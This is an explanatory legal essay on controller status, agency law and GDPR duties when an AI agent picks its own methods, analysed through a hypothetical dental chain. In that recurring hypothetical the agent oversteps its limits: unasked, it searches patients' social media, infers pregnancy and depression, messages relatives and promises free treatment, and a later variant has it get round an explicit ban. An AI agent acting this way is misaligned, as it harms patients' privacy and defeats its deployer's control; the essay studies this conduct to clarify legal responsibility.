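# Legal responsibility when AI agents choose their own methods

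## What does the law mean by deciding purposes and means?

An AI agent is software built on a language model that takes a goal from a person, then chooses and carries out the steps towards it. Companies use AI agents to write code, book travel, deal with customers and handle office administration. When an agent breaks a rule or causes harm, several bodies of law assign responsibility according to who set the purpose of the activity and who controlled the method. When humans do the work, the same organisation has usually done both. With an AI agent, a human still sets the purpose, but quite possibly no human chose the method.

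A hypothetical case shows the difficulty. A chain of dental clinics loses money when patients miss appointments. A manager gives an AI agent access to the booking system, the patient list, a messaging account and a web browser, and tells it only to reduce missed appointments. The agent searches patients' social media for reasons why they stay away, and infers from their posts that one patient is pregnant and another has depression. It messages patients' relatives to ask them to get the patient to the clinic, and promises one patient free treatment if he comes. Nobody at the chain told it to do any of this or approved it beforehand, and the manager finds out when complaints arrive.

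In this field, the chain is called the deployer, meaning the organisation that puts the AI agent to work. The company that built the model or the AI agent is called the supplier.

### How the method comes to be the AI agent's own

The example requires no unusual technology. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) describes a language model with added software for planning, memory and tool use. The model plans by breaking a large task into smaller ones, often by prompting itself to go step by step. It uses external storage as memory, and it calls other programs through their programming interfaces to query a search engine, read a company's internal data or make a payment. At the clinics, planning would produce a sub-task such as "find out why these patients miss visits". The browser let the agent search social media, and the messaging account let it act on a guess about somebody's sister by texting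 her.

In ordinary automation, a person writes the steps. A program that texts every patient the day before a visit follows a script, and if the script is unlawful, its author can be asked about it. *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems* (2025) defines agentic AI systems as ones that pursue a specified goal "without relying on pre-defined behavioral scripts". Desai and Riedl (2026) write in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* that older software, such as web crawlers and trading systems, has a bounded set of possible responses, which an engineer can at least in principle analyse for errors. An AI agent built on a language model has no such bounded set, because it can output more or less anything that a person can put into words.

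The lack of a script matters more because goals are hardly ever complete. Desai and Riedl borrow an example from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook, in which a chess program that can act beyond the board might distract its opponent and make illegal moves. It would be pursuing its objective by methods its programmer never wanted. The clinic manager's instruction was also incomplete, because it mentioned appointments but not privacy.

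In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) distinguish goal autonomy from solution autonomy. Goal autonomy is the power to set the goal, and on their account only the human user has it (their "user" is the deployer in the dental example). Solution autonomy is the power to choose the means and change them as new information comes in, and the user grants it to the AI agent. They add that an agent can recruit other AI systems as assistants and act directly on outside systems, for instance by starting a transaction. So the manager kept goal autonomy and gave the agent solution autonomy, possibly without thinking of it as delegating anything.

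The line between purposes and means is less clear than the terms suggest. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026), a framework for supply chains, sets out five levels of autonomy, and a human owns the goal at all of them. As the levels rise, the AI agent first executes tasks, then also forms them, then breaks down the goal, and at the top two levels interprets it. Interpretation is the difficult case, because "reduce missed appointments" could mean sending better reminders or quietly dropping unreliable patients from the books. A deployer that leaves that choice to software has set a purpose only in a limited sense. The same activity can also be classified differently by different people. For the chain, finding out what is going on in a patient's life is a means, but the patient might well call it a purpose in its own right.

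Why should lawyers care who picks the steps? Reed and colleagues start from the ordinary assumption that people answer for what they control, and argue that an AI which makes decisions and implements them without human intervention can break that link. They see no such change where the AI only analyses and presents information. If the AI agent had sent the manager a list of suggestions and she had clicked "message the relatives", a human would have taken that step. (Whether she read the list first is another matter.)

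### Three tests of control

Most of what the AI agent did at the clinics used personal data, so if the chain operates in the EU, its first problem is the General Data Protection Regulation, or GDPR (European Parliament and Council, *Regulation (EU) 2016/679*, 2016). The GDPR places the main duties on the "controller", which Article 4(7) defines as whoever, alone or jointly with others, "determines the purposes and means of the processing of ...". The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, says in its *Guidelines 07/2020 on the concepts of controller and processor in the GDPR* (2021) that this means deciding the "why" and the "how". A controller must decide both and "cannot settle with only determining the purpose".

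Read literally, that sentence makes it hard to call the dental chain a controller, because the chain determined little more than a purpose. The Board lets others settle practical details, but it reserves the "essential means" to the controller, such as which data to use and about whom. It is less strict about who inside an organisation makes the decisions. In one of its examples, a marketing department chooses the channels, the customers to target and the data for an advertising campaign, with considerable independence. The company is still the controller, because the campaign belongs to its business and serves its purposes. The example gives only limited support for treating the chain as a controller, since the company's own employees made the choices.

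The controller test exists to establish who owes duties. A patient who wants to see what the clinics hold on her, or to have the inference about her pregnancy deleted, needs someone to contact. The Board therefore treats controllership as a question of fact, which the parties cannot change by contract, and favours a broad reading of the term to avoid gaps in protection.

Agency law deals with a different problem and uses the word "agent" in an older sense than computer science does. A legal agent is a person who acts for another, the principal, and can change the principal's legal position, as a purchasing officer does when she signs a contract for her firm. As Desai and Riedl explain, an agent in computer science is a tool that augments our capacity, while legal agency extends the principal's legal personality. The standard American statement of the doctrine is the American Law Institute's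 *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), a summary of judge-made law that courts often follow, though it is not legislation. Section 1.01 defines agency as a relationship, agreed to by both sides, in which the legal agent acts "on the principal's behalf and subject to the principal's control".

A principal can have "control" over a legal agent without choosing each step. According to the official commentary, which Desai and Riedl quote, the principal must keep the capacity to assess the agent's performance, give instructions and end the relationship. In Desai and Riedl's own example, a boss tells an assistant at three in the afternoon to get a document to an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning, but doesn't say how. The assistant sends it by FedEx for $150, although UPS would have cost $100 and the postal service $75. The choice of courier was still probably within the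 assistant's authority, because a reasonable person in that position, knowing that the matter was urgent, could believe that the boss had agreed to it.

These rules on authority determine whom a promise or a contract binds, including whether the chain has to honour the free treatment promised to the patient. Under section 2.01 of the Restatement, a legal agent has actual authority when she reasonably believes, from what the principal has conveyed, that the principal wishes her to act as she does. Under section 2.03, she has apparent authority when an outsider reasonably believes that she is authorised to act for the principal, and that belief can be traced to something the principal said or did.

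Kolt cannot simply apply section 1.01 to the software, though. He quotes a comment in the Restatement that a computer program cannot be a principal or a legal agent, and that "at present" programs are "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". He calls this the apparent consensus, but notes that "at present" allows for change and that a number of scholars disagree. Writers who use agency law to discuss AI agents are therefore sometimes applying it and sometimes only reasoning by analogy, and it is worth checking which.

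Employment law has the test that is most explicit about method. Section 7.07 of the Restatement treats a legal agent as an employee when the principal controls the "manner and means" of the work or has the right to do so. The US Supreme Court used nearly the same words in 1989 in *Community for Creative Non-Violence v. Reid*, a copyright dispute over a sculpture. The Court took its test from the general law of agency. It asked whether the hiring party had a "right to control the manner and means" of production, weighed other factors, none of them decisive, and held that the sculptor was an independent contractor.

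The label helps to settle who pays. Under vicarious liability, an employer is liable for the wrongs its employees commit within the scope of their employment, but someone who hires an independent contractor is generally not liable for the contractor's negligence. A patient whose relatives have received messages about her may want damages, which the AI agent has no money to pay.

"Control" means different things in these doctrines. The GDPR uses the word "determines", which suggests that somebody actually made a decision. Agency and employment law require only a right to control, whether or not anyone exercises it. The chain made no decision about social media, but it could have typed "do not contact relatives" or switched the AI agent off. The difference between the two tests is easy to overstate. In the sculpture case, the hiring party conceded that a right to control is often hard to prove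 without evidence that somebody exercised it. The European Data Protection Board also describes the controller as whoever exerts a "decisive influence" on purposes and means, which leaves some room for argument.

### Attribution and fault

Once a test has identified a person, rules of attribution treat an act as that person's own, or make them answer for it, whether or not they did anything wrong. Other rules also require fault, meaning intention, knowledge or a lack of reasonable care on that person's part.

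For the employer, vicarious liability is a form of attribution. A delivery firm must pay damages when its driver carelessly knocks someone down on his round, even if it trained and supervised him impeccably. A claim that the firm itself was negligent is a fault claim, so the injured person would have to show that the firm failed to take reasonable care against a foreseeable risk. A single rule can also combine attribution and fault. Vicarious liability doesn't require the employer to be at fault, but the employee must have committed a legal wrong, and most such wrongs involve some kind of fault. If an AI agent takes the driver's place, it is unclear whose fault would satisfy that condition.

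Reed and colleagues draw a related distinction between kinds of regulatory duty. Data protection law and UK financial regulation require firms to achieve outcomes, and in theory the reason for a failure is irrelevant. The rules for online platforms require care and skill in identifying and reducing risks. This distinction is between duties, whereas attribution and fault are ways of tying an act to a person, but the two distinctions correspond fairly closely because a regulator enforcing an outcome does not, in theory, have to ask what anyone knew. Reed and colleagues argue that in practice regulators treat outcome duties as something like due diligence, because they are more lenient with firms that followed official guidance and because no governance system can prevent every failure.

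Fault is the part of legal responsibility that AI agents complicate most. Reed and colleagues cite Henry Fraser and Nicolas Suzor, who argue that coherent accountability requires knowledge and the ability to control at the same time, and Andrew Selbst, who suggests that many AI errors, perhaps most, are unforeseeable unless the system is explainable. Reed and colleagues think the problem extends to responsibility for human agents and for machines, because that also depends on foreseeability and precautions. That seems too broad for employers, since the Restatement's rule on vicarious liability mentions neither foreseeability nor precautions.

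The clinic manager did not know that the AI agent was reading patients' posts. Reasonable people could disagree about whether she should have expected it after giving the agent a browser and a list of names, and their answer might change as such stories become common. A fault rule requires an answer to that question, but an attribution rule might not.

The question for each of these bodies of law is whether anyone still meets its test when a human set the goal and software chose the method. Switching on the AI agent, or having the power to stop it, might be enough to count as determining the means. It may also be that nobody meets the test, or that the person who does is an engineer at the supplier who has never heard of the clinics. If someone does meet it, it is still unclear whether attributing the agent's conduct to them is enough for liability, or whether they must also have been at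 fault, even though they had no idea what was happening.

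## Does a company stay the data controller when its AI agent picks the data and the steps?

Under the GDPR, a controller is whoever "determines the purposes and means" of processing personal data. The dental chain set a purpose, so any doubt is about whether it determined the means. On the existing case law, the chain is very probably the controller for everything the AI agent did with personal data at the clinics. But the EU's highest court reaches such results by reading "determines" loosely, and to fine the chain, a regulator must also establish fault.

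### Essential and non-essential means

In its *Guidelines 07/2020*, the European Data Protection Board distinguishes "essential means", which only the controller may decide, from "non-essential means", which the controller can leave to a processor (a separate person or company that handles the data on its behalf). The essential means are which data to process, about whom and for how long, and who may see them. The Board says these choices are closely linked to the purpose of the processing and to whether it is lawful, necessary and proportionate. The non-essential means are practical matters, such as the type of software and detailed security measures.

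In one of the Board's examples, an employer tells an outside payroll firm whom to pay, how much and by what date, how long to store the records, and what to pass on to the tax authority. The firm picks its own software and decides how to distribute access among its staff. The firm is a processor and the employer remains the controller, because the firm's decisions don't change whose data it handles or why.

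The AI agent at the clinics had much more freedom than that. It chose to use social media posts as well as booking records. It brought in relatives, about whom the chain had asked nothing, and by messaging them it revealed that the patient was missing appointments. If it also saved its guess about a patient's pregnancy for later use, it decided how long to keep the guess. The AI agent therefore chose the kinds of data, the people, the recipients and possibly the storage period, which the Board reserves to the controller. The chain chose the software, which is the Board's example of a non-essential means. The roles are almost the reverse of those in the payroll example.

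Had the chain hired a company that behaved like this, the Board's answer would be simple. A processor that goes beyond its instructions and starts to determine purposes and means becomes a controller for that processing, and regulators can penalise it. Nobody can do that to software, because a controller has to be a person, a public authority or some other body. The Board drew its line in order to sort out which of two parties was responsible for what, and inside the dental chain there is only one party. (Whether the supplier is a second one is a question about joint control.)

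Other passages in the Guidelines point fairly firmly to the chain as the controller. The Board suggests asking why the processing is taking place and who decided that it should take place for that purpose. It adds that an organisation that processes data in dealing with its own employees, customers or members will generally be the controller, and the clinics' patients are customers. The Board also regards someone as a controller even if they wrongly believed that they were not processing personal data.

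The Board also presumes that an organisation controls what its employees do with personal data as part of its activities. The exception is an employee who uses the data for their own purposes, such as setting up a company. An AI agent trying to fill the dental chain's appointments is not using the data for its own purposes. However, this presumption is about people, and the Board calls such presumptions rules of thumb that other facts can displace.

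### How much control the Court of Justice requires

The Guidelines are not binding. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has the final say on what the GDPR means, and since 2014 it has held parties to be controllers even when they had much less control over the details than the Board's list of essential means suggests a controller needs.

In *Google Spain v AEPD* (2014), the case that gave people a right to have some search results about them removed, the Court held that the operator of a search engine is the controller because it determines the purposes and means of its indexing. According to a summary by 5RB, a London barristers' chambers, it made no difference that Google had no control over the contents of the websites it indexed, or that it treated personal data like any other information. It also didn't matter that the data were already public, so any argument that the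 clinics' patients had posted publicly about their lives would fail.

The ruling supports treating the chain as a controller, because Google could be one without anyone there picking out a particular person's data. But Google ran the search engine as its own business and had decided, in general terms, how it would find and rank pages. The clinic manager had not decided, even in general terms, how the AI agent would look for reasons behind missed appointments.

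A closer case is *Tietosuojavaltuutettu v Jehovan todistajat* (2018), in which the CJEU considered notes that Jehovah's Witnesses in Finland took while preaching door to door. The notes recorded details such as names, addresses and beliefs, as a memory aid for later visits. The Court accepted that the preachers determined when they collected data, which data they collected and what they did with them afterwards. In the Board's terms, the preachers were choosing essential means. The Court still concluded that the religious community could be a joint controller with them, but left the Finnish court to check the facts.

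The Court reasoned that the community organised, coordinated and encouraged the preaching, for instance by allocating areas to its members. The notes served the community's aim of spreading the faith, and it knew in general terms that members were taking them. It could be a controller without having access to the notes or having given written instructions about them. The Court's test was whether someone "exerts influence over the processing of personal data, for his own purposes", and as a result participates in determining the purposes and means of that processing.

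The chain passes that test fairly easily, because it switched on the AI agent, connected it to the patient list and stood to gain from fewer missed appointments. But the preachers were people, so the Court already had somebody who had determined the means and only had to decide whether the community shared in determining them. The AI agent cannot be a joint controller with the chain.

The community also knew that its members took notes, whereas the chain did not know that posts about depression were being read. How much this difference matters depends on how one describes the activity. The chain did know that the AI agent would use patients' data to reduce missed appointments, and the Court relied only on knowledge at a general level. It also treated that knowledge as one circumstance among several, not as a separate condition.

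Five years later, the Court considered an organisation that hadn't agreed to the processing. *Nacionalinis visuomenės sveikatos centras* (2023) began in March 2020, when Lithuania's health minister told the national public health centre to acquire an IT system for monitoring people exposed to COVID-19. According to the CJEU, staff at the centre emailed a software company about an app, including the questions it would ask. The app appeared in the Google and Apple stores in early April, and 3,802 people gave it data such as their names, addresses, coordinates and personal identification numbers.

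But the centre never bought the app, had no contract with the company, and had not authorised the release. It later dropped the planned purchase for lack of funding. The Lithuanian data protection authority fined the centre €12,000 and the company €3,000. Each then argued that the other was the sole controller.

The CJEU held that the centre could be a controller even though it had not handled any data itself, had not expressly agreed to specific processing operations or to the app's release, and had never acquired the app. The centre had commissioned the app for its own objective and had played an active part in deciding the app's questions. It could have avoided being a controller only by expressly objecting before the app became available to the public, because the Court reasoned that the company could not then have been processing data on the centre's behalf.

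The centre's case matters for the dental chain because the centre had not agreed to specific operations, just as the manager had not agreed to the social media searches. The cases differ in that the centre helped to choose the questions, and therefore the data, while the manager did nothing so precise. But she did hand over the patient list, which determined some of the data and some of the people. The Board takes a similar view of outsourcing in its Guidelines, where a customer who adjusts a service's settings, and so influences whose data it processes, is a controller even without seeing the data.

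If the chain had typed "do not contact relatives" in advance, that would probably not have counted as an objection in the Court's sense. An objection from the Lithuanian centre would have gone to a company that could either stop or carry on at its own risk. A chain that types a prohibition and then leaves the AI agent running on the chain's own accounts has not distanced itself from what the agent does. A court would more naturally treat the instruction as a safeguard that failed, which is relevant to whether the chain was at fault but not to who the controller is.

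Guild (2024), in *When EU Data Protection Meets AI Tools*, describes the Lithuanian judgment as the first in which the CJEU's Grand Chamber dealt with legal responsibility for AI tools' use of personal data, although the term "artificial intelligence" does not appear in it. That reading is generous, because humans had drafted the questions the app asked and a company released the app without permission. The case is good authority that a controller need not approve each operation, but it leaves open what happens when no human chose the operation.

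### What regulators say about AI agents

Two regulators have addressed AI agents directly. One is Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, which finds the basic question fairly easy. Its *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026) describes AI agents as one of the means a controller might choose for its processing. Whoever determines the purposes and means is the controller, whatever form the means take. If the AI agent runs entirely on the controller's own systems, the AEPD sees nothing further to analyse about who is responsible. Its more complicated cases all involve outside services. In one AEPD example, an AI agent replaces an administrator who arranged travel. If the agent queries the same services as the administrator did, the organisation is doing the same data processing as before.

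The AEPD acknowledges that using an AI agent may change the processing, including by adding more types of data, additional profiling, people whose data should never have been involved, more storage locations and more parties. These changes closely match the Board's list of essential means. In the AEPD's view, none of them is inherent in AI agents, and they depend on how the controller configures the system and what safeguards it puts in place.

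It applies the same reasoning to the records of an AI agent's access to personal data. It traces each access to the system's design, its configuration or a user's prompt, and notes that the controller has influenced the design "at least by the fact of choosing" an AI agent. But the AEPD's list also includes "new purposes". If an AI agent can introduce those, the term "means" doesn't fully describe its role.

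*Data protection and privacy risks*, part of a report on agentic AI by the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), accepts that as AI agents become more autonomous, the organisations that develop and deploy them do not have full control over how the agents behave. These organisations still control whether to deploy an agent and how much risk to tolerate in doing so. The ICO also says that AI agents are not legal entities and that organisations stay responsible for using personal information properly.

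The ICO points out that many current AI agents let the deployer control more than whether to deploy them. A deployer can set a spending limit, restrict the agent to particular internal records or make it ask permission before it opens personal information. The clinic manager could have used any of these controls if her product offered them. However, the ICO expects it to become harder to specify fully what a user wants as autonomy increases. It says that identifying "one or more data controllers" will be essential, but not that the deployer will always be one of them.

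Choosing to run a risk is also different from determining how something happens. Someone who buys a dog accepts a risk, but few people would say that she decided whom it bites. The law may still have good reasons to make her pay for the injury. The ICO's point about risk is a good reason to hold deployers responsible, but it does not by itself show that they fit the wording of the GDPR's definition of a controller.

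Neither document binds a court. The ICO applies the UK's own version of the GDPR, and the CJEU's judgments from 2023 do not bind UK courts, although UK judges may consider them.

### Is choosing the AI agent a choice of means?

Reed and colleagues argue that when a controller decides to use an AI agent that can settle the purposes and means of processing for itself, nobody can separate what the agent then does from the controller's decision to deploy it. Deciding to use the AI, they write, "is a decision about the purposes and means of processing". They conclude that there is no basis for denying that the controller is liable for the agent's autonomous actions.

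In some of the Board's examples, choosing a ready-made tool is enough to make a company a controller. One company stores its customers' data with a large cloud provider, on standard terms that it can only accept or refuse and with little or no ability to customise the service. The company is still the controller because it decided to use that provider for its own purposes. The Guidelines also cite *Fashion ID*, a 2019 CJEU judgment, in which a website operator participated in determining purposes and means by embedding a social network's plug-in to get more publicity for its goods.

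The analogy is weaker than it looks, because a storage service's customer knows when it signs up what the service will do with its data. *Fashion ID* is also limited, because the operator was a controller only for the operations whose purposes and means it had helped to determine, not for what happened to the data before or after them. The dental chain might argue that it determined the use of the patient list but not the later social media searches. But the Board warns that where several parties are involved, steps that look disconnected one by one may form a single set of operations with a joint purpose. The chain's argument has some merit, but it would probably fail because everything the AI agent did at the clinics was aimed at missed appointments.

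Reed and colleagues say that data protection authorities already share their position, and give three examples. They report that in March 2023 the Italian authority temporarily banned ChatGPT because it was including personal data in its outputs without a legitimate ground. The French, UK, Italian and Greek authorities took action against Clearview AI, a facial recognition company that had scraped and indexed more than three billion facial images. They held the company responsible for the scraping and refused to attribute it to the algorithm. The Dutch tax authority used a scoring system that marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected of fraud, and argued that no human had personally decided to discriminate. The Dutch data protection authority rejected this argument, reasoning that an organisation that deploys a decision-making system and uses its output takes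 on regulatory responsibility.

These examples support the argument less than Reed and colleagues suggest. OpenAI and Clearview were answering for systems they had built, and Clearview's was designed to collect faces. The Dutch example is the most useful because the organisation argued that the software had made the decision. But the people who run a scoring system know that it will produce a score. None of the three organisations had given software a goal and then found that it had devised its own way to reach that goal.

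The argument is also partly circular. It starts with "the controller" deciding to use an AI agent, but whether the deployer is the controller is the question in doubt. It then treats the controller as automatically liable, although being the controller is not enough on its own to justify a fine.

The more serious worry is that the argument turns "determines" into a fiction. If a company can determine the means by switching on something that determines them, it is hard to think of a deployer who would fail the test. Much in the Guidelines supports this objection. The Board expects the controller to be "fully informed about the means that are used" so that it can make an informed decision. A processor that offers a predefined service must give the controller a detailed description of it, the controller must actively approve the way the processing works, and the processor may not later change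 essential elements without approval. The clinic manager did not approve the way the AI agent processed the data, and nobody could have described it to her in advance because nobody knew what the agent would do.

The Board's treatment of professionals strengthens the objection. When a company hires a law firm for a dispute, the Board regards the firm as the controller because the firm decides which information to use and how. In another of the Board's examples, a company asks a market research agency for statistics, and the agency produces them from data it collected independently, using its own methods. The agency is the sole controller, and the company has no particular responsibility under data protection law. Both clients should be controllers if choosing someone who will choose the means counted as choosing the means.

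A reasonable reply is that the law firm and the agency each had purposes of their own and could take on a controller's duties. The firm has its own professional role, and the agency gathered data for its own market research business. An AI agent has no separate business and no legal existence, so it is more like the independent-minded marketing department in the Board's advertising example. The department's employees are people whom a company can train and discipline, and who can refuse. But the Board's reasons for treating the company, rather than the department, as the controller apply equally to the chain and its missed appointments.

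This reply makes the answer depend partly on whether anyone else can be held responsible. That is a policy reason, and it does little to show who decided what. The CJEU is open about the policy. It reads the definition of controller broadly so that people's data get effective protection, and in the Lithuanian case it held that a controller answers both for processing it carries out itself and for processing carried out on its behalf. It would be more candid to say that the chain is responsible for the AI agent's choices because the agent made them on the chain's behalf. Controllership here is mostly a rule for attributing the agent's choices to the deployer, once the deployer has chosen the goal and put the agent to work.

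But "fiction" is too strong a word for many deployers. Suppose the chain had limited the AI agent to booking records and patients' own phone numbers, told it to message nobody else, and set a date for deleting its notes. The chain would then have been an ordinary controller, because it would have decided all the essential means and left the AI agent only the timing and wording of reminders. The word "determines" loses most of its meaning only when the deployer sets no limits at all. Even then, a court has good reason not to let the deployer off, since doing so would reward companies for taking less care.

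### When a regulator can impose a fine

In *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023), decided on the same day as the Lithuanian case, the CJEU settled the separate question of whether the controller also pays a fine for a breach. Deutsche Wohnen was a Berlin property company with about 163,000 housing units. It kept tenants' identity documents and their tax, social security and health insurance data in an electronic archive, without ensuring that it needed them or that they would ever be erased. The Berlin data protection authority fined it about €14.4 million and imposed 15 smaller fines.

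A Berlin court closed the case because, as it read German law, an authority could fine a company only after establishing that a human being, such as a director or another representative, had committed the offence. That rule would have shielded companies that deploy AI agents from many fines, since often no such human exists. The CJEU rejected it. A company is liable for breaches by its directors, its managers and "any other person acting in the course of the business" on its behalf, and the authority does not have to identify an individual first. An AI agent is not a person, so the phrase doesn't literally cover it. But the Court also made controllers responsible more generally for infringements committed on their behalf, and that wording could more easily cover an agent's actions.

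The Court also helped companies by holding that a data protection authority may fine a controller only if it committed the infringement intentionally or negligently. It rejected the position of the German, Estonian and Norwegian governments and the Council of the EU, who wanted to let member states allow fines without fault. The threshold is low, however, because it is enough that the controller "could not be unaware of the infringing nature of its conduct", whether or not it realised that it was breaching the GDPR. The company's management need not have acted or even known about the infringement.

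With an AI agent, whether the controller is at fault depends on what counts as its "conduct". Nobody at the chain knew about the messages to patients' relatives until the complaints came in, but the manager knew that the software had been given a patient list, a browser and a messaging account with no restrictions. A regulator would surely treat giving the software that access as the conduct. It could add that the AEPD has published a list of what AI agents may do with data, and that the ICO has warned that they may infer sensitive information even when the purpose doesn't call for it. A pregnancy and a depression are that kind of information. So the chain was probably negligent, and if it left the AI agent running after the complaints, it would have trouble denying intent. For breaches of the GDPR's basic principles, the maximum fine is €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever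 is higher. In setting the fine, the authority has to consider what technical and organisational measures the controller had in place.

A deployer might try to use an exception in the CJEU's ruling in the Lithuanian case. A regulator can normally fine a controller for what its processor did on its behalf, but not if the processor acted for its own purposes, in a manner incompatible with the framework or detailed arrangements the controller had determined, or in a way that nobody could reasonably think the controller had consented to. The clinics had no framework for the AI agent to depart from, so the chain would have to rely on the consent exception. It could plausibly argue that no dental business would agree to text a patient's sister about him.

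The exception would better fit a more careful chain. Suppose a chain had banned social media searches and contact with relatives and tested the AI agent thoroughly, but the agent still found a way round the ban. If a human processor had done this, the exception would very likely apply, and the processor would be responsible as a controller in its own right. Applying the exception to an AI agent would leave nobody responsible, which is a strong reason not to extend it. Another reason is that the Court wrote it for processors, which are separate persons.

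The careful chain may not need the exception, because it can argue that it was not negligent, but it would still be the controller. *Deutsche Wohnen* requires fault for fines but does not set the same condition for the regulator's other powers, such as reprimands, orders and a ban on the processing. A patient can also ask the chain to delete the guess about her pregnancy, however careful the chain was.

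## Can a controller meet its duties without knowing the methods in advance?

As the probable controller, the dental chain has to state a specific purpose, collect only the data it needs and inform people of who will receive their data. It also needs a legal ground for using sensitive data, and has to assess serious risks beforehand. These duties seem to depend on a controller knowing roughly what it will do with people's data before it starts, but the clinic manager could not have described the AI agent's methods when she switched it on.

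Mark Fenwick, Paulius Jurcys and Timo Minssen argue in National Law Review's *When 'Agentic AI' Meets Data Protection Laws* (2026) that the GDPR and AI agents are fundamentally mismatched. They say the GDPR assumes that a human decides in advance which data to collect, how to use them and when to delete them, whereas nobody can predict what steps an AI agent will take. The Spanish and UK regulators reply that the duties have not changed and that deployers can design their systems to meet them. The regulators are mostly right, because a controller can meet most of these duties by deciding what the AI agent can reach, without knowing what it will do. But a deployer that gives an agent an open-ended goal and broad access probably cannot meet them, and sensitive data are the hardest case.

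### Stating a purpose

The GDPR's purpose limitation principle allows controllers to collect personal data only for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and bars them from later using the data in ways incompatible with those purposes. A controller that wants to use data for a new purpose, without consent or a specific law permitting it, must apply the compatibility test in Article 6(4), which covers factors such as the link between the old and new purposes, the sensitivity of the data and the consequences for the person.

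The clinics' patients gave their names and phone numbers to get dental treatment. Sending them a reminder easily passes the test. Using their names to find their social media posts and look for signs of depression very likely fails it. Nobody at the chain applied the test, because nobody knew about the searches. Fenwick, Jurcys and Minssen give a similar example, in which an AI agent with access to a fitness tracker begins by monitoring steps and later infers burnout or a heart condition. They say an AI agent cannot pause partway through a task to carry out an Article 6(4) assessment.

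That claim is too strong, because a deployer can set some AI agents to ask permission before they open personal information. The National Law Review article itself recommends compliance controls that operate while the software is running. But a manager who has to approve every new use of data loses some of the time that the agent was meant to save.

The article also confuses purpose with method when it argues that purpose limitation becomes meaningless because nobody can know an AI agent's "actual intent and action trajectory" in advance. The GDPR requires a controller to specify its purpose, not every step towards it, and the chain's purpose throughout was to reduce missed appointments.

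According to the article, defenders of the current law would let a controller declare a broad operational objective at the outset. The ICO warns that organisations could then set purposes broad enough to cover anything the AI agent might do. "Reducing missed appointments" is probably specific enough, whereas "improving the patient experience" would fit almost any use of data. A broad new purpose also doesn't settle whether the chain may reuse data it already holds. The AEPD says that a controller has to tell people about a new purpose before it uses existing data for it.

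### Collecting only what is necessary

The principle of data minimisation allows a controller to use only the personal data necessary for its purpose. A person planning a task can ask which records it requires, but an AI agent with an open-ended goal may have to search first and find out afterwards what was useful. The AEPD is particularly concerned about "deep research" AI agents, which can analyse hundreds of internet sources by themselves. It warns that, without controls, they could scrape scattered personal data on a massive scale and compile exhaustive reports on individuals without a legitimate basis. The clinics' AI agent did something similar on a smaller scale, and some of the posts it read presumably did not help explain missed appointments.

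The AEPD still treats minimisation as a matter of design. In its example, an organisation needs to know whether an employee is on the guest list for an event. It could download the whole list, which would mean processing everyone else's data, or it could ask the organiser about that one employee. It could also use a "zero-knowledge" technique, which confirms a fact without revealing the underlying data. The AEPD notes that its example does not specify whether a human or an AI agent does the checking. In both cases, minimisation depends on how the organisation designs the processing and what instructions it gives.

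The comparison is fair as far as the duty goes. If the manager had told a receptionist to do whatever it took to reduce missed appointments, and the receptionist had looked patients up on Facebook, the chain would have had much the same problem. But the guest-list task is narrow enough that its designer can foresee the excessive method and rule it out, whereas nobody could list all the excessive ways to reduce missed appointments.

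Human staff also know many things that an employer never has to write down, such as not to text a patient's sister about his teeth. Reed and colleagues reject a simple analogy between AI agents and staff for related reasons. They argue that agents are less predictable than employees because they do not make decisions as people do. An agent may also tolerate risks that its deployer would not, and it cannot reliably explain why it acted. The controller has the same duty as it does with staff, but the duty is harder to meet, which is a reason to give an agent less access than a receptionist would have.

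The ICO similarly says that organisations should not give AI agents access to information just because it might be useful in future. It compares this to the security principle of "least privilege", under which each user or program gets only the access its job requires. The people it consulted disagreed about how to apply this. Some wanted deployers to choose the data for each purpose at the start, and perhaps add more once the AI agent had proved reliable. Others preferred to start with broader access, because context helps an AI agent perform better.

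Fenwick, Jurcys and Minssen go further and call rigid minimisation "no longer feasible" if society wants to use what these systems can do. Their argument is really about lost usefulness, and minimisation has always made organisations do without some data they would have found useful. The chain could have run its AI agent on booking records alone. The agent would still have sent better-timed reminders, but it would have collected less information about why patients stayed away.

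### Telling people who receives their data

When a clinic collects data from a patient, the GDPR requires it to tell her why it wants the data, who will receive the data (or at least what kinds of recipient) and how long the clinic will keep the data. The chain's privacy notice might mention dental laboratories and insurers, but it probably wouldn't mention patients' sisters.

The AEPD says that AI agents will often add recipients to those a controller foresaw, and that the controller must tell people who the recipients are. If the agent sends patient data to another company's language model, the chain can name that company before it switches the agent on. It could not have named the relatives, because the agent chose them later. The rules on storage periods are more flexible, because a controller that cannot give a precise period may instead explain how it will decide on one.

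The timing is different for data from other sources, such as social media. As the ICO explains, the controller then has to inform people within a reasonable period. The GDPR sets a limit of one month, or less if the controller first uses the data to contact the person or discloses them to someone else. In principle, a chain could let its AI agent find new sources and tell patients afterwards, as long as it kept a record of what the agent had read. (Not many dentists would want to send that letter.)

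The ICO uses the term "invisible processing" for cases where people do not know that an organisation has their data and so cannot exercise their rights. It expects the problem to grow as AI agents exchange information with each other where people cannot see it. But it says that controllers' obligations "remain the same" and that controllers must work out how to meet them before the processing begins.

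### Having a ground for sensitive data

Telling patients afterwards cannot make an unlawful use of sensitive data lawful. Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits the use of "special categories" of data, including data about health, religion and sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. One exception covers health care, so a clinic can record a patient's allergies. That exception seems unlikely to cover a guess about depression that the AI agent made to fill appointments.

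The other exceptions don't help the chain much. It never asked for explicit consent. The ICO says valid consent may be difficult to get with AI agents unless people have a genuine choice, for instance because the service also works without the sensitive data. The exception for data a person has "manifestly made public" might cover a patient who announced her pregnancy in an open post. But the clinics' AI agent inferred the pregnancy, and a patient does not make something public just because software can work it out from what she wrote.

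For ordinary data, such as the relatives' phone numbers, the chain could try to rely on its legitimate interest in reducing missed appointments. The AEPD says a controller using this ground must identify the interest, show that the processing is necessary for it, and check that the rights and interests of the people concerned do not override it. The chain could not weigh a sister's interests without knowing that the AI agent might contact her.

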